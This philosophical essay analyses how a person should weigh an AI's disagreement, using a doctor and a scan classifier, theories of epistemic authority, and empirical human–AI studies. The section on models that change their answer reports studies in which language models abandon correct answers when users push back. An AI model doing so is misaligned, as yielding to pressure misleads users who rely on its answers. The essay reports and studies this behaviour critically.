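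Two people may be equally likely to judge a question correctly, but not equally likely to be right if they disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who expects an acquaintance to be as likely as he is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming. He is so sure of the answer that if she denied it, he would put the chance that he was right at 95 per cent. He therefore considers her a peer before he hears her answer, but would not if they disagreed. Two students who have often compared their mathematics homework, by contrast, are peers even when they disagree, because each was right in 40 per cent of their past disagreements and both were wrong in the other 20 per cent. The doctor needs this second kind of figure, showing how often the classifier is right on the scans where the two of them disagree, and neither party's overall score provides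 it.

### A human right 80 per cent of the time and an AI right 90

Suppose the doctor is right about 80 per cent of shadows and the classifier about 90 per cent, and the only possible answers are "scar" and "tumour". Suppose first that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The chance of each combination is then a product:

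- both right: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- only the doctor right: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- only the classifier right: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- both wrong: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

With two possible answers, the readers agree when both are right (0.72 of the scans) and when both are wrong (0.02), for a total of 0.74. They are right in 0.72 / 0.74, or about 97 per cent, of the cases where they agree.

The doctor alone is right on 8 per cent of the scans and the classifier alone on 18 per cent, so they disagree on 26 per cent. The classifier is right in 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 per cent, of these disagreements. If the doctor has only the two records to judge by, her confidence that a scan shows a scar should fall from 80 per cent to 31 per cent when the classifier disagrees.

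Now suppose that the doctor and the classifier are as accurate as before but are wrong together on 8 per cent of scans instead of 2. Faint shadows may fool them both, or the classifier may have been trained on doctors' labels. The doctor is wrong on 20 per cent of scans, so she is wrong alone on 20 − 8 = 12 per cent. The classifier is wrong on 10 per cent, so it is wrong alone on 10 − 8 = 2 per cent. Both are right on the other 78 per cent.

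| Of 100 scans | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 2 |
| Only the classifier right | 18 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Agreements | 74 | 86 |
| Agreements that are right | 72/74 = 97% | 78/86 = 91% |
| Disagreements | 26 | 14 |
| Disagreements in which the classifier is right | 18/26 = 69% | 12/14 = 86% |

When errors overlap, agreement is weaker evidence and the more accurate party's dissent is stronger evidence. Agreement is weaker because the same thing may have misled both the doctor and the classifier. The classifier's dissent is stronger because overlap turns six of each party's solo mistakes into shared ones. That reduces the classifier's solo mistakes from eight to two, while the doctor still has twelve. If the classifier erred only when the doctor did too, it would be right whenever they disagreed.

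The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *h* be the human's error rate, *a* the AI's, and *w* the rate at which both are wrong together:

agreement is right = (1 − h − a + w) / (1 − h − a + 2w)

the AI is right in a disagreement = (h − w) / (h + a − 2w)

Error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, with *w* set to 0.02 or 0.08, give the figures in the table, which are averages over all the scans. If the classifier catches nearly every tumour but often mistakes scars for tumours, the doctor should calculate separate figures for each label.

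The formula also applies to an AI that might be no better than chance. If the AI is right half the time and its errors are independent of the doctor's, *w* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the AI is right in (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 20 per cent of disputes, so the doctor's confidence stays at 80 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person who can't tell which party is better placed should respond as she would to a peer. That is sensible advice for disagreeing with a neighbour about property tax, because she knows roughly how reliable neighbours are. But her best estimate of an untested AI's accuracy may be 50 per cent, in which case its disagreement gives her no reason to change her confidence.

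We have less reason at first to trust an AI whose faculties differ from ours. But if the difference leads it to make different mistakes, its agreement is stronger evidence than a similar mind's would be. The doctor who is 80 per cent likely to be right rises to 97 per cent when a classifier that makes different mistakes agrees with her, but only to 91 when most of the classifier's mistakes are ones she makes too. Christensen makes this point about people. If someone is 92 per cent sure of a claim and learns that a peer has separately reached 91, she should become more confident, whereas averaging the two figures would make her slightly less so. The peer's result suggests that she didn't make a mistake. If the two started from even odds and their errors are independent, the combined figure is about 99 per cent.

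Different faculties do not guarantee different mistakes, though. A blurred scan can mislead both human and AI readers. The hospital has to count how often both are wrong on the same scan, and error consistency, measured by kappa, is one way to express the result. Kappa is 0 in the independent case and (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46, in the case with shared errors.

### When the second opinion is another AI

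A user who doubts one chatbot's answer may ask another. The more mistakes the two systems share, the less informative the second answer is. Suppose each system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they are right in 81 of every 82 cases where they agree, or nearly 99 per cent. If they are both wrong on 8 per cent of questions, they are both right on 88 per cent, so they are right in 88 of every 96 cases where they agree, or about 92 per cent, which is only slightly better than asking one system.

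The evidence suggests that real systems lie between these cases. In the pointing tests in *From Seeing to Reporting*, a second model repeated 39 per cent of GPT-6.1's errors. That is a large overlap, because a picture has many wrong places to point at and two systems with unrelated errors would seldom choose the same one. Models also resembled each other more than they resembled people on the coloured-grid puzzles and in the older picture tests, which suggests that a person is often a better check on a model than another model.

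Running the same model again is the weakest way to check its answer. Christensen observes that a man who has worked out a sum learns nothing about whether 43 is right by noting that he got 43, but should be reassured to hear that his friend got 43 too. A second run of the same model is more like the man noting his own answer than hearing his friend's. If a hospital runs a thousand copies of one classifier and they all agree, it has no more evidence than it would have from one copy.

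Models may share errors because they share training text, or because developers treat their data in the same way. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, describe how this happens with labels. When the people labelling examples disagree, developers commonly keep the majority's answer and discard the rest, so the system inherits the majority's blind spots. Two companies that do this are likely to produce systems with matching faults if they draw on the same group of people, though the faults may be quite different if the groups differ. Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish this from "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions adopt the same or very similar models, but the result could be the same for someone seeking a second opinion, such as a loan applicant whom every bank's program rejects.

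### The doctor, the classifier and a colleague

Writers on medical ethics have asked what a doctor should do when a system like the classifier contradicts her, and Pozzi and colleagues sort their answers into three groups.

The first is deference. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens consider a dermatologist and a program that classify a patch of skin differently and with similar confidence. They find it hard to say how much weight she should give the program when she can't see how it works, but they think deferring would seem reasonable, since its developers probably trained and tested it on the opinions of several experts. A program trained this way is likely to share experts' mistakes. If it is still more accurate than she is, the calculation shows that sharing their mistakes makes it more likely to be right when it contradicts her, but makes its agreement less reassuring. The argument also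 assumes that the program is accurate about skin cancer, while a test against experts' opinions shows only how well it matches the experts.

The second answer is to let the doctor overrule the machine. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and many medical guidelines have similar rules. Pozzi and colleagues criticise such rules for not specifying when overruling is justified. They cite an accident in 2015 at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where a human overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people suffered serious injuries.

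Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose the third answer, which they call the rule of disagreement. If an AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's, another doctor should give a second opinion. They argue that doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility with each other but not with a machine.

How well this works depends on whose errors overlap. Suppose the doctor and the classifier err independently and disagree on 26 scans in 100, and the hospital follows the colleague in each dispute. If the colleague is right 80 per cent of the time and errs independently of both, he will settle about 21 of the 26 correctly, compared with 18 for the classifier. But doctors trained in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, the colleague was right on 70 of the 80 scans that the doctor read correctly, but on only 10 of the 20 that she misread. At those rates, he backs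 her in 7 of the 8 disputes in which she is right and corrects her in 9 of the 18 in which she is wrong. He therefore settles 16 of the 26 correctly, two fewer than if the hospital had followed the classifier.

The colleague's opinion is still useful if the hospital treats it as evidence rather than as the deciding vote. When he agrees with the classifier, it is right in 9 cases out of 10. When he agrees with the doctor, it is right in 9 out of 16, so the classifier is only slightly more likely to be right than the two doctors. Discussion may work better than counting opinions, because the doctor may notice her mistake if the colleague can explain what he saw and why it matters.

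Pozzi and colleagues also object that the rule treats agreement as safe. A doctor and a program can be wrong together, and then the program's output strengthens her mistaken belief, a problem that Rosenbacke and colleagues call false confirmation. How serious this is again depends on how many errors the two share. If the hospital always follows the classifier, it makes 10 mistakes in 100 scans. When errors are independent, 8 of these occur in disputes, where a second opinion might catch them. When errors are shared, only 2 do, and the rule never prompts a second opinion on the other 8. But Pozzi and colleagues go too far when they say that treating agreement and disagreement differently is unwarranted unless one already knows who is right. Even when errors are shared, following the classifier leads to a mistake in 14 per cent of disputes, compared with 9 per cent of agreements. A hospital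 that can get only a few second opinions should use most of them on disputes and some on a random sample of agreements.

One proposal is that doctors should first find out what kind of disagreement they have with an AI. Its example is an imaginary system that advises on blood clots in the lung. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot, damaged kidneys and a history of bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers to wait and watch. They may disagree because they have different evidence. She has seen that the patient is stable and heard that he fears another bleed, while the system may have had little more than the scan. They may also accept the same evidence but weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding differently. The doctor might settle on a short course of treatment, which neither had suggested.

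Pozzi and colleagues are right that no percentage can settle a dispute like this one, because it is partly about which risks are worth taking for this patient. But their point applies to treatment, not diagnosis. Whether a shadow is a tumour or a scar is a question of fact, so a compromise such as a short course of treatment can't settle it. Whether the doctor's own reading should still carry any weight alongside a better reader's is a separate question.

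### Models that change their answer

Unlike the classifier, a language model replies to objections. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how models do this. In the study, 14 models answered questions on subjects such as health, law and history, and a scripted user then challenged each answer. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and some attacked the model's competence or its right to give advice. The study collected 32,340 replies.

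The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of the replies, softened it in 18 per cent, dropped it in 15 per cent and replaced it with a different one in under 2 per cent. Their manner was a poor guide to whether they had changed the claim. They apologised in a third of the replies, but kept the original claim intact in 59 per cent of those. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent, although overall the differences between models did not follow their size or ability.

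Alnasser and colleagues did not score whether each change was an improvement, so these figures describe how models behave but not how well they reason. Another language model classified what had happened to each claim, and its choice among four categories matched a human expert's only 71 per cent of the time, about as often as two experts matched each other. Earlier work they cite did measure accuracy. In 2024, Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46 per cent of their answers after a user asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. In 2025, Kumaran and colleagues reported that models were overconfident in their first answer yet overreacted when contradicted.

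When two people disagree and each moves toward the other's view, each is responding to evidence that they may have made a mistake. A user who asks a model "Are you sure?" gives it no such evidence, except perhaps that the user has doubts. If the model then drops a correct answer, the user can't count the resulting agreement as confirmation, because the second answer mostly repeats the user's own view.

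A model's reply to an objection can help a user judge its first answer if the model drops its answers more often when they are wrong. Suppose a model is right in 69 per cent of its disputes with a user, as the classifier was. If it drops 40 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, the user learns nothing from its reply, and the chance that its first answer was right remains 69 per cent. Now suppose it drops 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. Out of 100 disputes, it keeps about 55 right answers (0.8 × 69) and 12 wrong ones (0.4 × 31), so an answer it keeps is right about 82 per cent of the time. It drops about 14 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so an answer it drops still had about a 43 per cent chance of being right.

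Few users know these rates for the model they are using. A tenant who suspects that her chatbot is wrong about the month's notice can still weigh its first answer, given before she objected, against her own opinion. For a second answer, she can ask a different system without mentioning what she thinks. Arguing with the first one can help if it produces a reason or a clause that she can check in her lease, but it may only refer her to someone else. When users challenged legal advice in the study by Alnasser and colleagues, the models referred them to a lawyer or another outside authority in 49 per cent of replies.

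## Should an AI's verdict replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them?

Suppose the hospital has established that the classifier reads shadows better than the doctor does. She still has her own reasons for thinking that this shadow is a scar, such as its smooth edge. Some philosophers hold that she should stop basing her opinion on them and believe the label simply because the classifier gave it. On this view, called preemption, an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. On the total evidence view, the label is one more piece of evidence, perhaps by far the strongest, and she should weigh it with the rest.

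### Raz and Zagzebski on preemption

The idea that a verdict should replace one's own reasons comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If two neighbours take a quarrel about a fence to an arbitrator, the arbitration is pointless unless both treat her ruling as settling what to do. A neighbour who adds the ruling to his original reasons, and then acts on whichever side seems stronger, hasn't accepted her authority.

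Zagzebski applies this to belief. She says that when an authority believes something, that fact replaces a person's other reasons for or against believing it, rather than being added to them. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, the person gets this new reason whatever the authority believes, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had a reason to believe the opposite.

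Zagzebski gives two conditions, either of which can justify treating a source this way. The first is that the person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to get the truth by believing what the source believes than by working it out herself. The second, discussed earlier, is that the resulting belief is more likely to survive her own reflection.

Christoph Jäger's survey of the debate, also called *Epistemic Authority*, suggests that replacing one's reasons means no longer basing a belief on them, which is different from ignoring them. The doctor may still notice the smooth edge and agree that it counts in favour of a scar, but she must not base her belief on it. Some critics doubt that anyone can do this, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology needs investigation. Dormandy objects that Zagzebski's principle excludes the reasons on both sides, which is more than Raz asked for.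 On Raz's theory, a law against killing excludes people's reasons for killing, but they may still refrain because killing is wrong.

### When mixing does worse

The main argument for preemption is Raz's track-record argument. If an authority is right more often than you are, you probably worsen your record each time you depart from its verdict, and you can match its record only by following it every time.

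The doctor who was right about 80 scans in 100 and the classifier that was right about 90 can illustrate this. With independent errors, they disagreed on 26 scans, and the classifier was right about 18 of those. The doctor's final score depends on what she does in the disputes:

| In the 26 disputes, the doctor | Right, out of 100 scans |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own reading | 80 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 85 on average |
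| Always follows the classifier | 90 |
| Overrules it in 6, where she has an earlier scan | 94 |
| Overrules it in 12, where she feels sure | 88 |

The coin does worse than simple obedience, as Raz says. But suppose she has last year's scan in six disputes, which the classifier hasn't seen, and she is right in five of them. If she overrules the classifier in those six and follows it elsewhere, she beats both the classifier and her unaided self. In the last row she goes by a feeling of certainty instead, and she is right in only five of the twelve cases. When there are two possible answers, overruling an authority improves accuracy only in a group of cases where one's own answer is right more than half the time. Private information can identify such a group, but confidence alone may not.

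The argument also fails to distinguish two things that preemption demands, adopting the authority's verdict and discarding one's own reasons. A doctor who always accepts the classifier's label can still use her own reading to decide how confident to be in it. On the earlier figures, she should be 97 per cent confident when the label matches her reading and 69 per cent when it doesn't. If she discards her reading, she has to be 90 per cent confident in every case.

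The Brier score measures how much this reduces the accuracy of a person's confidence. It averages the squared gap between that confidence and the truth (1 if the label is right, 0 if it is wrong) over all cases, so lower is better. The doctor who is always 90 per cent sure scores 0.090, and the one who uses her own reading scores 0.075, although both accept the same labels.

When errors overlap, as in the earlier example where both were wrong on eight scans, the correct figures are 91 and 86 per cent. The second doctor's score is then 0.0897, so she gains almost nothing by remembering her own reading. Her reading would add nothing if she agreed with the classifier equally often when it was right and when it was wrong. With overlapping errors, she agrees with it 87 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent when it is wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent when errors are independent.

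An authority's record alone doesn't determine whether its verdict should replace one's own reasons. A doctor may have little to add to the verdict of a consultant who shares her training and has seen everything she has seen, but she has more to add to that of a classifier with the same record as the consultant whose mistakes are quite different from hers. If an AI's faculties differ in kind from a person's, and its errors differ too, the person has a reason to keep using her own judgement.

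Arnon Keren accepts preemption but rejects this defence of it. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), he argues that Zagzebski overlooks important differences between political and epistemic authority. One of them, as Zagzebski reports it, is that an investor must sell a share or keep it, while a believer can suspend judgment. Suppose a right belief earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and suspending judgment earns nothing. If the doctor follows the classifier in all 26 disputes, she earns 18 points and loses 24, so she should suspend judgment in all of them. Zagzebski replies that authorities can suspend judgment too, and that one still does best by suspending when they do. But the classifier has no information about the doctor's disagreement, so she needs her own reading to find out which labels are doubtful.

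### What the authority may not have considered

Jäger's first objection to preemption is that authorities aren't omniscient. He retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and gave no reason before setting off. Bocheński obeyed, but nothing in the story shows that the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

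In *Epistemic Authority*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption that depends on this point. They argue that someone who learns an authority's view typically gets a reason to think that it comes from a better evaluation of her own evidence, which gives her a defeater for her own evaluation. This is plausible for the consultant, who has read the doctor's notes. It is less plausible for the classifier, which has no notes to read, and fails completely for last year's scan.

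Some defenders of preemption say that a question leaves an expert's domain when a layperson's method of answering it is at least as good as the expert's. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a woman looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing, she needn't defer to him. Jäger finds this odd, since the astronomer would presumably also lose his authority if she saw the comet. Their view may still give her the right advice. But if every question on which a layperson has good independent evidence falls outside the authority's domain, preemption and the total evidence view will recommend much the same beliefs.

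Preemption also faces a problem when the doctor and the classifier agree. If the doctor thinks the shadow is a scar because of its smooth edge, and the classifier then labels it a scar, preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on the edge. Jäger calls this "unhinging" a belief from a good basis, and he thinks it looks like a step backwards. Dormandy argues that the authority's opinion and one's own reason often support a belief better together than the authority's opinion does alone. She also notes that having both is safer. If the hospital discovers that the classifier's training scans were mislabelled, a doctor who still relies on the edge has a reason left for her belief.

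Preemptionists reply that weighing one's own reason with the authority's verdict counts that reason twice, because the authority has probably used it already. Jäger answers that "the edge is smooth" and "an authority believes it's a scar, partly because the edge is smooth" are different reasons. They are, but they overlap as evidence, as do two newspapers that print the same agency report. The better answer is that people should count a reason only for what it adds to the verdict, and it adds less when they share most of the authority's errors.

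On Dormandy's own view, reasons against an authority's verdict have no force, because someone with far more evidence and skill has presumably allowed for them. If those reasons still have some force, the source is only a lesser kind of superior, as a supervisor is to an advanced doctoral student. By that standard, the classifier isn't a full authority for the doctor, though it may be one for her patient, who has no earlier scan and couldn't read one.

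An authority's verdict can also be absurd. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor suddenly tells her to take 4,000 pills a day should stop treating him as an authority. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, denies that being outrageous is in itself a reason to reject an expert's judgment, since some outrageous judgments are true. But a layperson can reject such a judgment without relying on her own view of the subject if other experts disagree, if the expert has made a logical mistake, or if the judgment implies something false in another field. A chatbot's user can apply these tests too, but a classifier that outputs only a label provides no reasoning to check for logical mistakes.

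Another worry is that people want more from authorities than correct beliefs. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) contrasts a "Hobbesian" authority, whom people simply follow, with a "Socratic" one, who helps them see how much their own reasons are worth. A good teacher doesn't want a pupil to throw away his reasons and memorise her conclusion. Here the language model has an advantage over the classifier. When its output includes the objection that "harm" changes meaning in the reader's argument about promises, he can re-examine the argument and may learn something even if he rejects the objection.

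### Does an authority have to do what I do, only better?

Zagzebski defines an epistemic authority as "someone who does what I would do if I were more conscientious or better" at getting the truth. This seems to require some likeness between the authority and the person who defers. The doctor can regard the consultant as doing what she does, with more care and experience. She cannot easily regard the classifier that way, because it sorts scans partly by features she could not see however careful she was.

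But Zagzebski also counts GPS systems as authorities, and a GPS doesn't find a route the way a more careful driver would. Her first justification condition compares only how often each source reaches the truth, so she can count GPS systems as authorities under it even if they don't fit the definition. She adds that authority between people is stronger and more interesting because it involves trust and a willingness to submit to someone. A classifier's authority lacks these, but deference doesn't require them.

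Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". Lange explains that this depends on defining an authority as a source better placed to supply reliable information, which doesn't require having beliefs or being able to give reasons. Hauswald's view therefore doesn't need the shared-faculty premise. It doesn't lead to preemption either. According to Jäger, Hauswald is among the critics who think preemption is never the right response, even to a human authority.

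Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. Accountability matters when something goes wrong, and it also gives people an incentive to be careful. But once someone has measured a model's accuracy, the measurement already includes any effect of its lack of accountability.

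People may also treat a system as an authority when it isn't one. *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Cabitza, 2026), a user study of how people attribute authority to AI, found that trust in automation was a primary factor. That explains why people defer, but general trust in machines is no evidence about a particular one. Jäger's preferred definitions guard against this mistake by requiring that an authority actually be substantially better placed. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent.

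### Lange's case against AI preemption

Lange accepts for the sake of argument that some AI systems are authorities, but he denies that their outputs should replace users' own reasons. He takes three objections to this kind of replacement, called preemption, from the debate about human authorities and argues that each is stronger when the authority is an AI.

One objection to preemption is that it encourages uncritical deference. A system with a good record can seem infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. This is a real risk, but preemption doesn't require that assumption. A doctor can let an AI's label replace her own reasons and still believe that one label in ten is wrong. But if she discards her own reading, she can't use it to help find out which labels are wrong.

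Lange also fears that deference can entrench misplaced trust. Jennifer Lackey argues that someone brought up among extremists will conscientiously judge the group's leaders to be reliable, and that preemption then leaves him no way to correct the mistake. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities if authority requires real superiority, but he admits that this is no practical help to someone who trusts them. Lange thinks AI makes the problem worse because it can shape what its users see without their noticing, and shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them. The second reason fits the classifier better than a language model, which may express doubt or change its answer. With either system, a track record that someone outside the user's circle has checked offers protection that a trusted leader's followers usually lack.

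Lange's third objection is about unhinging. A human expert who gives no reasons still works within a framework that allows others to reconstruct some of them. A doctor who gives up her reasoning for an opaque label gets no other reasoning in its place, so she comes to depend on the system without understanding the case. That may be acceptable if she wants only a true belief about this shadow, but it is a serious loss if she also has to explain the diagnosis to the patient or notice when the system fails.

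Lange's alternative is to treat an AI's output as a contributory reason, one that a person integrates with her own. His working rule is that a user should defer to an AI authority by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
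- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The rule is easy to apply, but it is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing all the evidence. When none of the four situations applies, the rule requires the user to defer and disregard her own ordinary reasons. One such reason is the doctor's own reading of the scan that she and the AI both have. Her reading isn't new evidence in Lange's sense, and she may not be reliable enough to count as a conflicting authority, but it still bears on how likely the label is to be right, so a total evidence view would use it.

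In the fourth situation, an AI's likeness to a person also matters again. The doctor can judge whether a colleague has overlooked something by drawing on years of experience of what doctors consider. With a classifier, she has to know what data it received. With a language model, even that isn't enough, because a fact in the text it read may have had little influence on its answer. So an AI can be an authority without resembling a person, but the lack of resemblance makes it harder for a person to tell when to set its authority aside.

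Lange claims three advantages for his account. It maintains users' skills, because they must watch for the four situations. It gives a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral claims about responsibility. And it explains why people can be right to distrust a system that hasn't been shown to be reliable. He concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities, although some narrow tools for reading medical images come close. The third advantage isn't unique to his view, since preemptionists also require reliability before deferring. The argument for oversight assumes that people improve the result when they step in, which experiments can test.

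### Human, AI or both?

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, so people have no obligation to rely on a system just because its predictions are accurate. A summary by their colleagues in Zurich, IBME's *New Publication*, adds that an AI can have only weak authority, and only in some contexts. But they say that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority.

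Those who say an AI can't be an expert may be right about what "expert" means, but people also rely on thermometers, which aren't experts either. Whether a human and an AI together make better judgements than either alone is a separate, empirical question.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that had tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to outperform the stronger party when that was the people and to underperform it when that was the AI. The combination also underperformed on decision tasks, while results were more favourable for tasks that involved creating something.

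The doctor who tosses a coin fits this pattern. She gets 85 answers right, which is more than the 80 she gets on her own but fewer than the classifier's 90. So the average loss doesn't show that people contributed nothing of value, because they may have had useful information and used it in the wrong cases.

An experiment with professional radiologists supports this explanation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023) varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not always do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and wrongly treated the two as independent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless training can correct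 these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

Results from later trials vary. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a 2025 paper by Ethan Goh and colleagues, reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial gives no evidence that adding a doctor's judgment improved on the model's answers.

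In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they liked. Replacing their own reasons with the model's verdict (preemption) wouldn't have closed this gap. The models did well when they received the full scenario, but participants often left out details that a good verdict depended on.

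In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, an AI sorted mammograms by risk. Radiologists then read the low-risk ones once and the high-risk ones twice, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among about 106,000 women, this method found 6.4 cancers per thousand, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, and required 44 per cent fewer readings. In 2026 Jessie Gommers and colleagues added that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial had no group that relied on AI alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on the AI, but it shows that combining the two can beat ordinary human practice on a large scale.

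These experiments measured the accuracy of people's final answers, so they can't settle whether preemption or the total evidence view correctly explains what justifies a belief. A doctor can reach a correct answer either by replacing her own reasons with the AI's verdict or by weighing the two together. People often weigh evidence badly, but that doesn't show that the evidence was worthless.

Still, a person who knows that she weighs evidence badly has a reason to distrust her own weighing, and on the total evidence view she should take that into account. If biopsies show that the doctor is usually wrong when she overrules the classifier because she feels sure, she should stop overruling it for that reason. The total evidence view then leads to the same advice as Raz's. It still allows her to overrule the label when she has an earlier scan, as long as her record in those cases remains good.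 A hospital could keep that record for each doctor and calculate for her how likely the label is to be right given her reading.

### Losing the skill

Doctors can produce a useful independent reading only if they keep their skills. Lange hopes that people who weigh an AI's output instead of simply accepting it will stay in practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. After it was introduced, the rate in examinations done without it was 22.4 per cent.

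This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. But the doctors still moved the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove, so they hadn't handed over their judgement. If the AI did cause the decline, then keeping a person involved isn't enough to preserve their skill, and they may need regular practice without the AI.

The danger of losing the skill is a reason for the hospital to have doctors record their own reading before they see the label. This also stops the label from influencing that reading. If the doctor's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 70, and her errors were still independent of the classifier's, the chance that she was right when they disagreed would fall from 31 per cent to 21.

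## What if nobody can check the answer?

The hospital can use biopsies to learn whether its doctors are losing their skill. The reader has no similar way to settle his dispute with the language model about promises to the dead, because ethics and most of philosophy have no agreed record of right answers. Long-range forecasts can't be checked yet. People alive in 2100 will know whether a seaside town is still habitable, but a couple who want to buy a house there have to decide now.

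The calculations about the doctor and the classifier used error rates. The reader doesn't know his own or the model's error rate on moral questions, so he has to judge the model some other way.

### Disputes that spread

In some disagreements, each side has plenty of evidence about the other's reliability that doesn't depend on the disputed question. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) gives the example of two friends who get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922. Each can set that problem aside and still judge the other's arithmetic by her training and her answers to other problems.

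Elga contrasts them with Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann can set aside her reasoning about abortion, as the independence principle requires. But the two have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even without that reasoning, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She doesn't consider Beth a peer, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

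Beth can reason in the same way about Ann. If Ann tried to be fairer by setting aside the whole cluster of related questions, she would have almost nothing left to judge either of them by. Elga thinks that when people have to set aside this much, there may be no fact about how reliable they take each other to be. He compares this to a woman who can say what she thinks of Jennifer Lopez apart from what the tabloids report, but not what she would think apart from her belief that the Earth exists.

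Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, turns this into a scale. A disagreement about abortion should trouble you most when it is with a friend who shares the rest of your moral views, because those views give you reason to think she is a good judge. It should trouble you less with a political opponent, and hardly at all with Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you on every moral question. Zelda, at the far end, disagrees with you about everything, even the colour of snow.

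Nathan King objects that a person who can't tell whether she is better placed than her opponent should lose some confidence for that reason alone. Vavova replies that this rule demands too much. Zelda disputes every belief you could use to argue that you are reliable, so the rule would make you give up confidence in nearly everything. Vavova holds instead that you must move towards someone's opinion when you have good independent reason to think she is at least as likely to be right as you are. Without such a reason, the disagreement doesn't require you to change your mind, but it doesn't entitle you to feel sure either. Vavova adds that on hard moral questions the evidence is unclear and people's interests bias them, so a modest person will be close to suspending judgment before anyone disagrees with her.

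### Common ground with a language model

If the reader asks a chatbot whether people may kick puppies for fun or neglect their children, it will almost certainly give the same answer he would. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, points out that current models agree that pointless intense pain is bad. So although one might expect a mind with very different faculties to be near Zelda's end of Vavova's scale, the model looks like the friend whose disagreement should trouble the reader most.

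But agreement is evidence of good judgment only if good judgment helped to produce it. Suppose a mathematics textbook prints the answers to the odd-numbered exercises at the back. A pupil who copies them will agree with the teacher on every one, but this doesn't show the teacher how he would do on the even-numbered ones. Nearly everyone who has written about kicking puppies thinks it wrong, so a model could learn to say so without being any good at questions on which people are divided, such as the one about promises to the dead.

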